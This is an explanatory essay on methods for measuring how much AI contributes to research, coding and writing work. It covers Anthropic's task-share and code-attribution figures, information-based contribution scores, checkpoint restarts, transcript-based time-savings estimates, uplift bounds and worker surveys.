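According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, including 378 at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement. As of August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or above, and none was fully autonomous.

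The 26% is the share of work above a threshold, not Claude's share of the work. For example, Claude might do 90% of one task, which counts as leading, and 60% of each of three other tasks of equal size, which counts as collaborating. It would then lead 25% of the tasks but do about 68% of the work. Thresholds can also exaggerate change. If many tasks were just below the threshold for "leads" in February, a modest improvement could have moved them above it by August.

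Any such percentage also depends on how much weight each category gets. If Claude leads 26 of 100 categories and those take up a tenth of researchers' time, Claude's share is 26% if all categories count equally and 10% if they are weighted by time. Under time weighting, a task counts for less once Claude takes it over, because people then spend less time on it.

On Epoch AI's scale, Claude can also lead a task it did not choose, with a person picking the question and approving the answer. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the worry behind the measure as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The count would reflect a shift in who sets that direction only if setting it were one of the tasks and carried enough weight.

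Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and in Anthropic's version Claude rates Claude's work. A model might rate its own family's work too high or too low, and the two Claude models may share a misreading, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the ratings are right. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to monitor such figures. A good start would be to have people and another company's model relabel a random sample of the tasks, and then report kappa.

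### Roles instead of percentages in mathematics

Contributions to a proof are hard to measure by counting, because a single step can matter more than all the others together. *From Formulation to Articulation*, an October 2026 proposal by Chao Tian and Krishna Narayanan, rejects percentages partly for this reason. Time, length, number of steps, originality and importance would also all give different figures, and the contributions may depend on each other.

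Tian and Narayanan instead describe the roles at each stage of the research, on separate scales:

- **Formulation:** a human supplies the exact problem, the AI materially sharpens a human's question, or the AI finds the question and explains why it matters.
- **Solution:** the AI responds to a short prompt, works with people in a long exchange, or runs inside an automated system of tools, tests and other agents.
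- **Checking:** nobody has fully checked the reasoning, the authors have, an independent expert has, or a proof assistant has. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that verifies every step.
- **Explanation:** the AI writes the final account, the authors revise the AI's draft, or people construct the account themselves.

Another scale covers proofs that rest on computation. None of these scales gives a score for credit, and a more automated solution doesn't mean people did less, because they may have worked hard to design the search.

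Describing each contribution separately can preserve distinctions that an average would lose. Mahdavifar and Beirami proved the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, about how much a single bit computed from a string can reveal about a noisy copy of it. They disclosed that AI systems produced the proof under high-level direction. For the same paper's extension to several bits, the humans chose the constructions and interpreted the evidence. In another case, Papailiopoulos used AI agents to approximate the capacity of a channel that randomly deletes bits. He posed the question and steered the work, but said he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan infer that nobody had completely checked its reasoning, which is far more important to a reader deciding whether to rely on the result than the percentage of it that was AI.

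The accuracy of the scales depends on what researchers disclose. Tian and Narayanan leave many levels blank because researchers described their use of AI too briefly, and they mark others as inferred. In a typical acknowledgement, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) credits two GPT models with help in drafting and in developing "some proofs". Readers can use the paper's Lean files to check results by computer, but they can't tell from the acknowledgement who had which idea.

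Some researchers disclose much more about what AI contributed. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. The problem had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with minimal human intellectual intervention, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

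Tian and Narayanan's scales would record that humans formulated the problem and that the authors checked the proof. Reducing the statement to "100% AI" would omit both facts. The counterfactual baseline is also fairly easy to guess here. Experts had failed for decades to find such an algorithm, so without AI there would probably have been none in November 2026. Logs of ordinary office work rarely come with such evidence.

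### What the log leaves out

Contributions can begin before the transcript does. If an AI suggests an idea on Monday and the analyst types it into a new chat on Thursday, a coder who sees only Thursday's log will credit the analyst. The coder would also credit the analyst with an idea that a colleague suggested over lunch. Collecting more records helps, as when Anthropic included Slack messages, but it won't capture an idea that someone formed while reading the AI's answer and never wrote down.

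Importance is harder to account for, because most counts treat routine and decisive contributions alike. Suppose a market report has 40 requirements, 36 introduced by the analyst and 4 by the AI. One of the AI's requirements was to check whether the sales data were out of date. They were, and the report would have been useless without the check. By count, the AI shaped 10% of the report. Coders could give that requirement more weight, but to decide how much, they would need to know what would have happened without it. One way to find out is to replay the session with that turn removed.

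We can't answer that question from the log, which records only what happened with the AI. Without the suggestion, the analyst might have caught the problem a minute later during a routine check of every dataset's date, or the client might have received a worthless report. The transcript, kappa and the AI's 10% are the same in both cases, but the AI's suggestion is worth almost nothing in the first and the whole report in the second. Some researchers try to fill this gap by having a model read the transcript and estimate how long a person would have needed without AI, as in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026).

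## Measuring contribution from text, code and computation

Researchers can avoid labelling transcripts by measuring something a computer can count, such as lines of code, bits of information or the computation an AI needs to finish a task. These counts can be precise but still measure contribution poorly.

### Counting AI-written code

The best-known of these counts is the share of a company's code that AI wrote. To calculate it, software has to work out where each line came from. Anthropic describes how it does this for business customers of Claude Code. When a developer merges a pull request, the system looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after. It then compares the added lines with what Claude wrote, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. It leaves out auto-generated files and lines that contain only brackets.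 Code that a developer has changed by more than 20% no longer counts as Claude's.

Anthropic calls the results an underestimate. But the same dashboard shows the share of pull requests with AI-assisted code, which counts any pull request with at least one AI-assisted line. If a team merges ten pull requests of 100 lines each, and Claude wrote one line in each, that share is 100%, although Claude wrote 1% of the code.

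Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. This is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The remaining lines are not all human work, because the tracing has gaps and some lines are auto-generated. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that a later Anthropic securities filing put Claude's share of contributions to the codebase at over 90% for September 2026.

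Estimates of AI's share of code can depend as much on what counts as code as on the date. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines merged at Anthropic, but probably closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once.

AI's measured share also depends on what the denominator includes. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* divides the characters that developers accept from AI suggestions by those characters plus the ones they type, and leaves out pasted text. If a developer accepts 500 characters, types 500 and pastes 1,000 from an older file, the AI's share is 50%. Including the pasted text would lower it to 25%. Google has since put AI's share of its new code at 75%, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, but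 this is comparable with Anthropic's figure only if the two companies count the same things. Some published shares are estimates instead of counts. DX got the figure in *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* by asking developers how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote.

Open-source projects publish their commits (saved sets of changes), so anyone can count those that name an AI as author or assistant. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found such markers on 4.13% of commits to widely used packages in the first half of 2026. A search for fewer kinds of marker in fifteen large projects found 0.54%, and most of the difference came from the choice of projects. These counts miss undeclared AI use, and they count each commit once whether it changed one line or ten thousand.

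### Lines, effort and value

The share of lines each party wrote is a poor measure of effort because much human work produces no lines. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code. An engineer who spends a day looking for the flaw in 2,000 AI-written lines and then changes three of them has written only 0.15% of the lines.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of value, partly because AI can use more of them than a person would for the same feature. If an AI uses twice as many lines as a person would, and each writes half of a program's features, the AI's share of the lines is 67%. Kwa (2026), of METR, studied ten developers from METR's first trial who had completed tasks both with and without AI. They added an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% interval), so the increase could be small or very large.

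People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. If a programmer writes the same 100 lines as before and has an AI add 400 lines of charts that nobody needs, the AI's share of the lines is 80% but its marginal contribution is close to zero. For the same reason, growth in total lines is weak evidence of faster research. Line counts can also understate the AI's contribution. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the problem to a single debugging flag in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days, yet a fix like that may add hardly any lines.

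Public code also shows the gap between production share and uplift. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated functions (self-contained blocks of code) in more than 30 million commits. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US and raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%. If developers had still written as much by hand as before, an AI share of 29% would have raised output by 41% (29 ÷ 71). So AI seems mostly to have replaced code that people would have written anyway. The comparison is rough because the study measured output in contributions rather than functions, and its data end in 2024, before coding agents were common.

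### How much of a text the prompt predicts

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures a text in bits of information instead of lines. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A token with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so less likely tokens carry more information. For example, a token with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and one with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit.

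Adding up the tokens gives I(y), the information in the output y when the model hasn't seen the human's input. Repeating the sum with the input x in front of the model gives I(y | x), the information that the input leaves unexplained. The difference is the information that the input and output share, and

human contribution = [I(y) − I(y | x)] ÷ I(y).

If a text takes 1,000 bits to encode without the human's input and 700 bits with it, the human's contribution is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 30%.

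To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 each of news articles, poems, research paper abstracts and patent abstracts. They had AI models polish the full text, or write a new one from a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject of a few words. Average scores should fall as the human supplies less, and they did for every kind of text with both scoring models.

They also asked three people to compare 1,500 pairs of these cases and choose the one with more human contribution. The majority agreed with the measure 95.93% of the time, but the test included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements were among the closer pairs. The test also compares amounts of supplied text, such as a title against a whole article, so it doesn't show that the measure can tell a good idea from a bad one of the same length.

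As long as the probabilities are consistent with each other, an input can't share more information with the output than it contains itself, so a few decisive words will always score low in a long report. Suppose the model is equally likely to recommend entering a country or staying out in the market report, and the analyst tells it to recommend staying out. That instruction doubles the probability of the finished text, which amounts to exactly 1 bit. In a 1,000-bit report, the analyst's contribution is 0.1%, even if the recommendation saves the client from bankruptcy.

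Long inputs can earn the user too much credit. In one real conversation, a user pasted in a story and asked ChatGPT to rewrite it in the second person, and the human contribution came out at 93%. The calculation doesn't consider whether the user wrote the story, so an analyst who pasted in a report by a competitor or another AI could get a similar score. It also gives no credit for selection, even if an analyst generates fifty drafts from one prompt and carefully chooses the best.

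The score also depends on things the human didn't do. Asking for a longer text from the same title lowers it, as does raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its choices more random. Xie and colleagues regard both effects as correct, since the input then accounts for less of the output. That is reasonable for a share of information, but it means someone else could change the analyst's percentage by adjusting a setting.

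The measured percentage also depends on which model scores the text. Companies often don't release their models' probabilities, so Xie and colleagues also used a different, open model to score texts from several commercial models. The levels of human input still came out in the right order, but the percentages are less trustworthy than the ranking. If the example text took 800 bits under another model without the human's input and 600 with it, the human's share would be 25% instead of 30%.

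Xie and colleagues warn against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality. Informational contribution also doesn't measure uplift, because the 1,000 bits describe how improbable the finished text is under a model with no prompt, not what the analyst would have written without AI. A report with false figures could score the same as one with true figures.

### Estimating the human share without the prompt

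A teacher or editor usually sees only the finished text, not the prompt. For this case, Xie and colleagues estimate the minimum a human must have contributed. They assume that the prompt, whatever it was, made the text predictable enough to keep the information left unexplained below some limit per token. If the limit is 0.8 bits per token and a 1,000-token text contains 1,000 bits, the prompt left at most 800 bits unexplained, so the human supplied at least 200 bits, or 20%.

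These estimates agreed with people's judgements on 92.87% of the same pairs, almost as often as the version that uses the prompt. They also separated human from AI writing well on four collections of text.

But the formula simplifies to

minimum human contribution = 1 − limit ÷ average bits per token,

so it depends only on how surprising the text is on average. Someone who writes a formulaic cover letter entirely by hand could score near zero or even below it. Raising the temperature makes an AI's text more surprising, so it should raise this estimate, even though it lowers the score that uses the prompt. The 20% isn't a strict minimum either. Xie and colleagues set the limit one standard deviation above the average for a model's answers to 2,500 real prompts, so some genuine AI answers exceed it. The method is useful for detecting AI writing, but a student's mark shouldn't depend on it.

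### Restarting a task before and after an instruction

None of these measures shows what difference an instruction made to the work that followed. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Tasks to Turns*, come closer by saving a checkpoint before a human instruction and another after the AI has acted on it. Each checkpoint contains the conversation so far and, where possible, the files and other parts of the working environment. An AI then finishes the task from each checkpoint without further human help, using the same model, tools, budget and stopping rules. The researchers compare the quality of the final results and the computation needed to finish, measured in tokens.

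For example, if the AI passes all the tests from both checkpoints, but needs 40,000 tokens from the earlier one and 20,000 from the later one, quality is unchanged and the remaining computation has halved. But if the AI used 30,000 tokens between the checkpoints, finishing the job from the earlier checkpoint took 50,000 tokens in total instead of 40,000.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to 85 sessions with real users and to four sets of tasks where AI models gave the instructions. The last two columns of the table show percentages of the comparisons in which final quality was the same.

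| Tasks | Source of instructions | Comparisons | Same quality | Over 20% fewer tokens | Over 20% more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and text | Real users | 506 | 81% | 27% | 31% |
| Code repair | Simulated users | 1,188 | 94% | 63% | 20% |
| Command-line work | Simulated users | 644 | 80% | 32% | 33% |
| Maths, smaller set | Simulated users | 168 | 95% | 24% | 37% |
| Maths, larger set | AI teacher | 537 | 98% | 11% | 55% |

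With real users, final quality was identical in 409 of the 506 comparisons. It was better from the later checkpoint in 49 and worse in 48. Among the 409 ties, the AI needed over 20% fewer tokens in 112 and over 20% more in 128. Wang and colleagues conclude that equal quality can hide large differences in the work that remains.

A tie doesn't show that the instruction was useless. The scoring relied on tests and yes-or-no requirements, so it could easily miss an improvement in a program that already passed. The AI might also have failed from both checkpoints.

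The differences in computation are weaker evidence than they look. When Wang and colleagues restarted an AI several times from the same checkpoint, token use differed by more than a factor of three in about a tenth of pairs of runs, so a 20% difference for a single instruction could easily be chance. Chance alone would produce roughly as many large decreases as large increases, as in the real users' sessions. The code-repair results are harder to attribute to chance, because decreases were three times as common as increases and the pattern held when the researchers repeated the runs.

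Even there, guidance roughly doubled token use. An AI working alone on code repair used about 16,800 tokens per task. With a simulated user, the total was about 34,200, including 14,600 for the model that played the user.

### Judges who only read the conversation

Repeated runs cost money, which could be saved if a language model could predict the results from reading a session. Wang and colleagues tested four models this way on the tasks without real users. For each instruction, the models predicted whether the remaining computation fell, rose or stayed within 5%. The best model was right 53% of the time on average, while always choosing the most common answer for each set of tasks would have been right 58% of the time.

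The judges scored better on quality, with accuracies above 80% on three of the four sets, but only because quality seldom changed. Always answering "unchanged" would have been more accurate than every judge on every set. This is a good reason not to use models to estimate an idea's value, though it doesn't show that they can't label who proposed the idea, as they do in CoTrace.

### Isolating one instruction

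Wang and colleagues say their comparisons don't measure the causal effect of an instruction. The later checkpoint differs from the earlier one by the instruction and by everything the AI did next, including work it might have done anyway. That work tends to reduce the tokens still needed, but the longer conversation may increase them because the count includes text the AI has to reread.

To isolate the instruction's effect, researchers could make two copies of the earlier checkpoint, give the instruction to one and a neutral message such as "continue" to the other, and have the AI finish each many times under the same conditions. They would then compare the quality of the results and the total tokens used from that point on. Wang and colleagues mention such "controlled counterfactual continuations" as future work. Because token use varies so much, researchers would need about 50 runs of each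 copy, by a rough calculation, to measure one instruction's effect on computation to within 20%.

The result would still depend on what replaces the instruction. Replacing it with a neutral message would show what the instruction added to what the AI would have done alone, while replacing it with another user's instruction would show what this user added compared with the other. If either of two instructions would have led to the same bug fix, removing just one would show no effect.

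Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a comparison that needed fewer resources. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Nobody carried out the suggestions, so these judgments compared the actual results of the researcher's choice with a guess about what the suggestion would have led to.

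Restarting works much better for measuring the human's contribution than the AI's. Researchers can restart an AI from a checkpoint fifty times, and it won't remember the other attempts. To measure the value of the AI's suggestion to check the sales data, they would have to return the analyst to the moment before it, but the analyst would remember the suggestion.

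## Estimating how long the work would have taken without AI

Another way to measure what AI adds is to look at what a person produced with it and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. Dividing that estimate by the time the person actually spent gives the time savings factor:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI.

If an analyst uses AI to finish a report in 2 hours, and it would have taken 10 hours without AI, the speedup factor is 5. Some researchers report the same result as a time saving of 80%, because the work took a fifth of the time. A log can record the time spent with AI, but the time without AI is always an estimate, and several recent studies use a language model to make it.

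### METR's transcript study

Amy Deng of METR tried this method in February 2026 on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced that January. Deng wanted a cheaper alternative to randomised trials.

GPT-4o first shortened the transcripts by summarising what Claude had done in each turn, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5, acting as the judge, then read each shortened transcript, worked out which requests had succeeded, and estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output. The judge had to exclude failed or abandoned work, as well as work that existed only because of the AI, such as configuring agents or fixing trivial bugs that an agent had introduced. If Claude wrote a long design document, the judge had to count the time needed to arrive at the design rather than the time needed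 to write the document.

Deng measured the time spent with AI by dividing each day into 10-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, however many sessions the person was using. If an engineer types messages at 9:02 and 9:07, starts a second agent at 9:08 and sends another message at 9:41, the total is two windows, or 20 minutes, even if the agents run all morning. If the judge estimates that the resulting code would have taken two hours by hand, the factor is 6. The rule can overcount, since a one-word reply can add ten minutes, and undercount, since half an hour of reading code without typing adds nothing.

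The seven people's factors ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 after allowing for variation between days. The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. In one of this person's sessions, the factor was 196. After two messages, Claude had evaluated 23 software tools, which the judge estimated to be 13 hours of work.

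This person also used Claude Code for an average of 11.3 hours a day. Taken literally, a factor of 11.6 means each day's work would have taken about 130 hours without AI, which is more than three normal working weeks. It is hard to believe that METR got three weeks' worth of value from one employee each day, and Deng doesn't claim it did.

### How accurate the judge was

Deng compared the judge's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated another 8 from only the resulting pull requests and issues. On average, the judge came within a factor of two to three of the human estimate, with some larger misses. Deng considers this accurate enough to distinguish a factor of 1 from 10 or 100, but the judge can't reliably distinguish 4 from 6.

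On a logarithmic scale, the judge's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the human ones. This isn't directly comparable to the 0.67 that software developers achieved in a test by Anthropic. Anthropic compared developers' forecasts with the recorded time each task took, whereas Deng's 34 human figures were themselves estimates, so the judge could agree with them and still be wrong. Correlation is also unaffected by errors of scale, so if the judge doubled all its estimates, the correlation would still be 0.83, but every time savings factor would be twice as high.

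The judge tended to overestimate, giving a longer time than the human did in most of the 34 cases. It often counted a task as successful if the user left without complaining. Because it read each transcript separately, it could count work that someone undid in a later session. Its estimates were also for a generic experienced engineer, whereas METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would have been faster. When Deng asked several of them at the end of the day how much Claude Code had sped them up, all their answers were below the estimates from their transcripts.

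Deng therefore calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive AI made each person, partly because Claude Code transcripts leave out work done without Claude Code. Suppose a researcher spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the factor for the whole eight-hour day is 2.5. The bound is soft because a person could gain even more from AI tools that the transcripts don't cover, such as chatbots, though Deng thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

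### From conversations to the economy

Deng took the definition of the time savings factor from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory. They had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long the tasks would take a professional and how long the user had spent. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and AI reduced that by about 80%, a factor of 5.

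Claude could not see how long users spent checking or correcting its work after the conversation ended, so the estimated saving of 80% is probably too high. The randomised trials that Tamkin and McCrory cite mostly found smaller savings, and one found a slowdown. In the test against recorded times, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.67 for developers' forecasts. Claude had less information than the developers because it saw only each task's title and description. It also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones.

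Tamkin and McCrory then calculated that if the whole US economy adopted the AI of the time over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year. A note by METR reconstructs the calculation in a simplified form. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and it makes those tasks five times as fast. The gain is then

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.11 × 1.61 ≈ 0.177,

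which METR describes as around 17%. Spread over ten years, this is close to 1.8% a year.

The logarithm comes from treating the speed-up as many small steps. If the tasks take up 11% of the working day, making them 1% faster raises output by about 0.11%. If people respond by doing more of these tasks, so that they always take up 11% of the day, the small gains add up to 0.11 × ln 5. Economists use this approach, based on Hulten's theorem, to combine efficiency gains across an economy, but the theorem is reliable only for small changes. For a fivefold speed-up, the answer depends on how people rearrange their time.

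Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, calculated how much someone's total output would rise if they became five times faster at tasks that take up 10% of their time. The answer depends on how they respond to the speed-up and on whether the 10% refers to their time before or after they started using AI.

| How the person responds | Gain if 10% is the share before AI | Gain if 10% is the share after AI |
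|---|---|---|
| Does all tasks in the same proportions as before | 8.7% | 40% |
| Spends the same share of time on each task | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Moves time towards the faster tasks | 40% | 8.7% |

The last row assumes an elasticity of substitution of 2, which measures how readily people replace one kind of task with another. At that value, if the tasks AI speeds up take 10% of a person's time now, they took only about 2% before AI, so speeding them up saved little time on the original workload. Logs of AI use record what people do after adopting AI. Cunningham guesses that language models mostly speed up work people wouldn't otherwise have done, which would make the lower right corner of the table most relevant.

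When Anthropic (2026) later accounted for tasks where Claude failed, its estimate of the extra growth fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 based on ordinary conversations, or 1.0 based on use by software that calls Claude directly. Without that adjustment, the estimate was 0.7 to 0.9 points if slow tasks hold up the rest of a job, and 2.2 to 2.6 if workers can easily switch to faster ones.

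The treatment of rare tasks had an even larger effect. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times in the new sample of a million conversations would have given about 5 points a year. Anthropic instead chose a higher cutoff because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8. This makes the new estimates comparable with the old one, but it also means that getting 1.8 again is not independent evidence for that figure.

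### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to public code. Epoch AI had three language models estimate how long an engineer without AI would have needed for each pull request merged into the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It then took the median of the three estimates for each pull request and added up each contributor's daily hours.

Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with more than 24 hours of estimated effort rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% in the second quarter of 2026. Nobody can do more than 24 hours of unaided engineering in a day, so these days suggest that AI was helping. The 2% is only about two days out of 101, and the share was around 1% in each of the next two quarters. The rise from 1% at the end of 2025 to 5% and then 8% in the first two quarters of 2026 is based on much more data.

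The trend is more trustworthy than the level. The three models ranked the pull requests in nearly the same order, but the highest estimate for a typical pull request was 2.5 times the lowest. If the median estimates are twice the true values, the 8% consists of days with at least 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer could manage without AI. Epoch AI also had to infer working days from the dates of code changes. Someone who works all week but saves the changes only on Friday would appear to have done everything that day.

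Since the study doesn't measure how long contributors worked, it can't give a time savings factor. Epoch AI treats its results as an upper bound on the time saved because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

These methods all face the problem of task substitution, which is that people do different things once AI makes some tasks cheap. METR's note distinguishes three kinds of uplift:

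- **Uplift on old tasks** is how many times longer a typical day's tasks from before AI would take without AI than with it.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is the same ratio for the tasks a person chooses now that AI is available.
- **Value uplift** is how many times more valuable the person's output is with AI, after they have rearranged their work.

In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day and always spends half the time on documents and half on pull requests. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, so the engineer still writes four documents a day but goes from four pull requests to eight.

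With AI, the old tasks would take 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 8/6, or +33%. Without AI, the new tasks would take 12 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 12/8, or +50%. To calculate the value uplift, METR values the output, for illustration, at the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. The value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, or +41%.

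The value uplift falls between the other two because of what the engineer could have done instead. With AI, the old tasks would take only six hours, so the engineer could do a third more of each in a full day. An engineer who chooses a different mix must value it at least as much, so the value uplift is at least 33%. Without AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of each of the new tasks in eight hours, but chose the old mix instead. The old output must therefore be worth at least two thirds as much as the new output, which limits the value uplift to 50%. In general,

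uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves this under the assumptions that people know how long each task takes, that they choose the tasks that give them the most value in a fixed amount of time, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much.

The result comes from the study of price indices but uses time in place of money. When prices change, people buy different things, so statisticians can measure the change in the cost of living by pricing either the old shopping basket (a Laspeyres index) or the new one (a Paasche index). Konüs showed in 1924 that, under similar assumptions, the true change lies between the two.

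The bounds can be far apart when AI speeds up some tasks a lot. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and everything else in METR's example stays the same, the uplift is +67% on old tasks, +124% in value and +200% on new tasks. Deng's researcher, who spent half the day on coding that AI made 4 times faster, had a 2.5x uplift on new tasks. If the researcher also split the day equally before AI, the uplift is 1.6x on old tasks and, with the engineer's value formula, 2x in value.

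By this reasoning, Tamkin and McCrory's 17% should be on the low side, because they weighted tasks by how much time people spent on them before AI. METR nevertheless thinks the figure is probably too high, because each item in the occupational database that Tamkin and McCrory used covers many different pieces of work. For example, the translation of written materials includes both long legal documents and single paragraphs. If people mostly ask Claude to translate paragraphs that they would otherwise have left untranslated, a fivefold speed-up on those requests is weak evidence of how much faster translators could do their old work.

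The three uplifts can also fall in a different order when people don't choose the most valuable tasks. Suppose AI halves the time for documents instead of pull requests, but the engineer enjoys coding with an agent and spends seven hours on pull requests and one on documents. The uplift on old tasks is still 33%. The new tasks, two documents and seven pull requests, would take nine hours without AI, so the uplift on them is 12.5%. By METR's formula, the value of the output falls by about 6%, which is below both the old-task and new-task uplifts that were supposed to bound it.

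People may also misjudge how much AI helps, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or spend time on AI now because they expect the practice to help them later. And the result depends on how researchers divide work into tasks, which METR says has no standard method.

### Tasks people do only because they are cheap

The time savings factor is most misleading for tasks that nobody would have done without AI, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". If Cadillacs cost the same as Toyotas, many Toyota buyers would choose a Cadillac, but they wouldn't be richer by the old price difference.

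Someone who would not spend 20 hours building an app by hand, but will spend one hour building it with AI, presumably values it at between 1 and 20 hours of their time. The time savings factor for this task is 20, but that reflects the value gained only if the app is worth the full 20 hours. If it is worth 2 hours, the person has gained one hour of value, not 19.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them started building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools had already made such apps quicker to build, but not quick enough to be worth the effort. Although the drop from months to minutes can feel like an enormous gain in productivity, they argue that the gain in value was modest, because that author's earlier lack of interest in building apps suggests they weren't worth much. They think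 such tasks may partly explain why some workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while national productivity figures have grown only modestly.

Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI, seem to be common in AI-assisted work, although the evidence is thin. In Deng's study, a staff member who reviewed eight pull requests would not have done the equivalent of 3.5 of them without AI. That work accounted for about 47% of the estimated unaided time. If it were worth nothing, a factor of 4 for this person would fall to about 2.1. That is probably too low, since the work was presumably worth at least the time spent on it. In Anthropic's survey of its own staff, 27% of the work done with Claude would not otherwise have been done.

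In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers using coding agents, respondents described much of their use as exploration, work in unfamiliar areas, or tasks they would otherwise have put off. Those who said that part of it produced nothing valuable reported the same median time saving as the others, nine hours, so the reported saving doesn't show how much of the work was valuable.

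A task that nobody would have done without AI can still be important. An analysis that would take a month by hand might be worth three weeks of a researcher's time. The time savings factor would then overstate its value only slightly. Someone who has only the transcript can't distinguish that analysis from an app someone built for fun.

### Testing the estimates

Deng proposes checking the method against a randomised trial. In a trial designed like METR's, the judge could estimate unaided times from the transcripts of AI-assisted tasks, and researchers could compare those estimates with the times recorded for tasks done without AI. Since developers in such a trial list their tasks in advance, any disagreement would mostly reflect errors in the estimates rather than task substitution. If the judge's estimates implied a speedup of 4 and the trial measured 2, researchers could reasonably halve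 later estimates for similar work.

Such a trial would have to let people run several agents at once, because METR's first trial, which had developers work on one task at a time, may have missed gains from running agents in parallel. It would also face the problem METR (2026) had in its second trial, when developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The judge's estimates may most need checking on those tasks.

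An easier test would use code that people wrote before AI assistants existed, with records of how many hours it took. If the judge consistently guessed 10 hours for changes that took 5, researchers could correct for it. This would test Epoch AI's approach especially well, since its judges also work from finished code. But it wouldn't cover changes that nobody would have made by hand.

Neither test measures value. Cunningham suggests measuring it by adding a small burden to each task, such as five minutes of CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to block bots), and seeing which tasks people drop. If someone gives up on a task that takes ten minutes with AI because of the extra five, the task was worth at most 15 minutes to them, even if it would have taken a week by hand. Deng suggests the simpler approach of asking developers how much more valuable their output is with AI.

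## Asking people how much the AI contributed

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. One question was about speed, meaning how much longer tasks would take without AI. Three were about value, which METR defined as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". In substance, they were:

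- How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have delivered without AI?

The median answer on speed was 3x, while the medians on value ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

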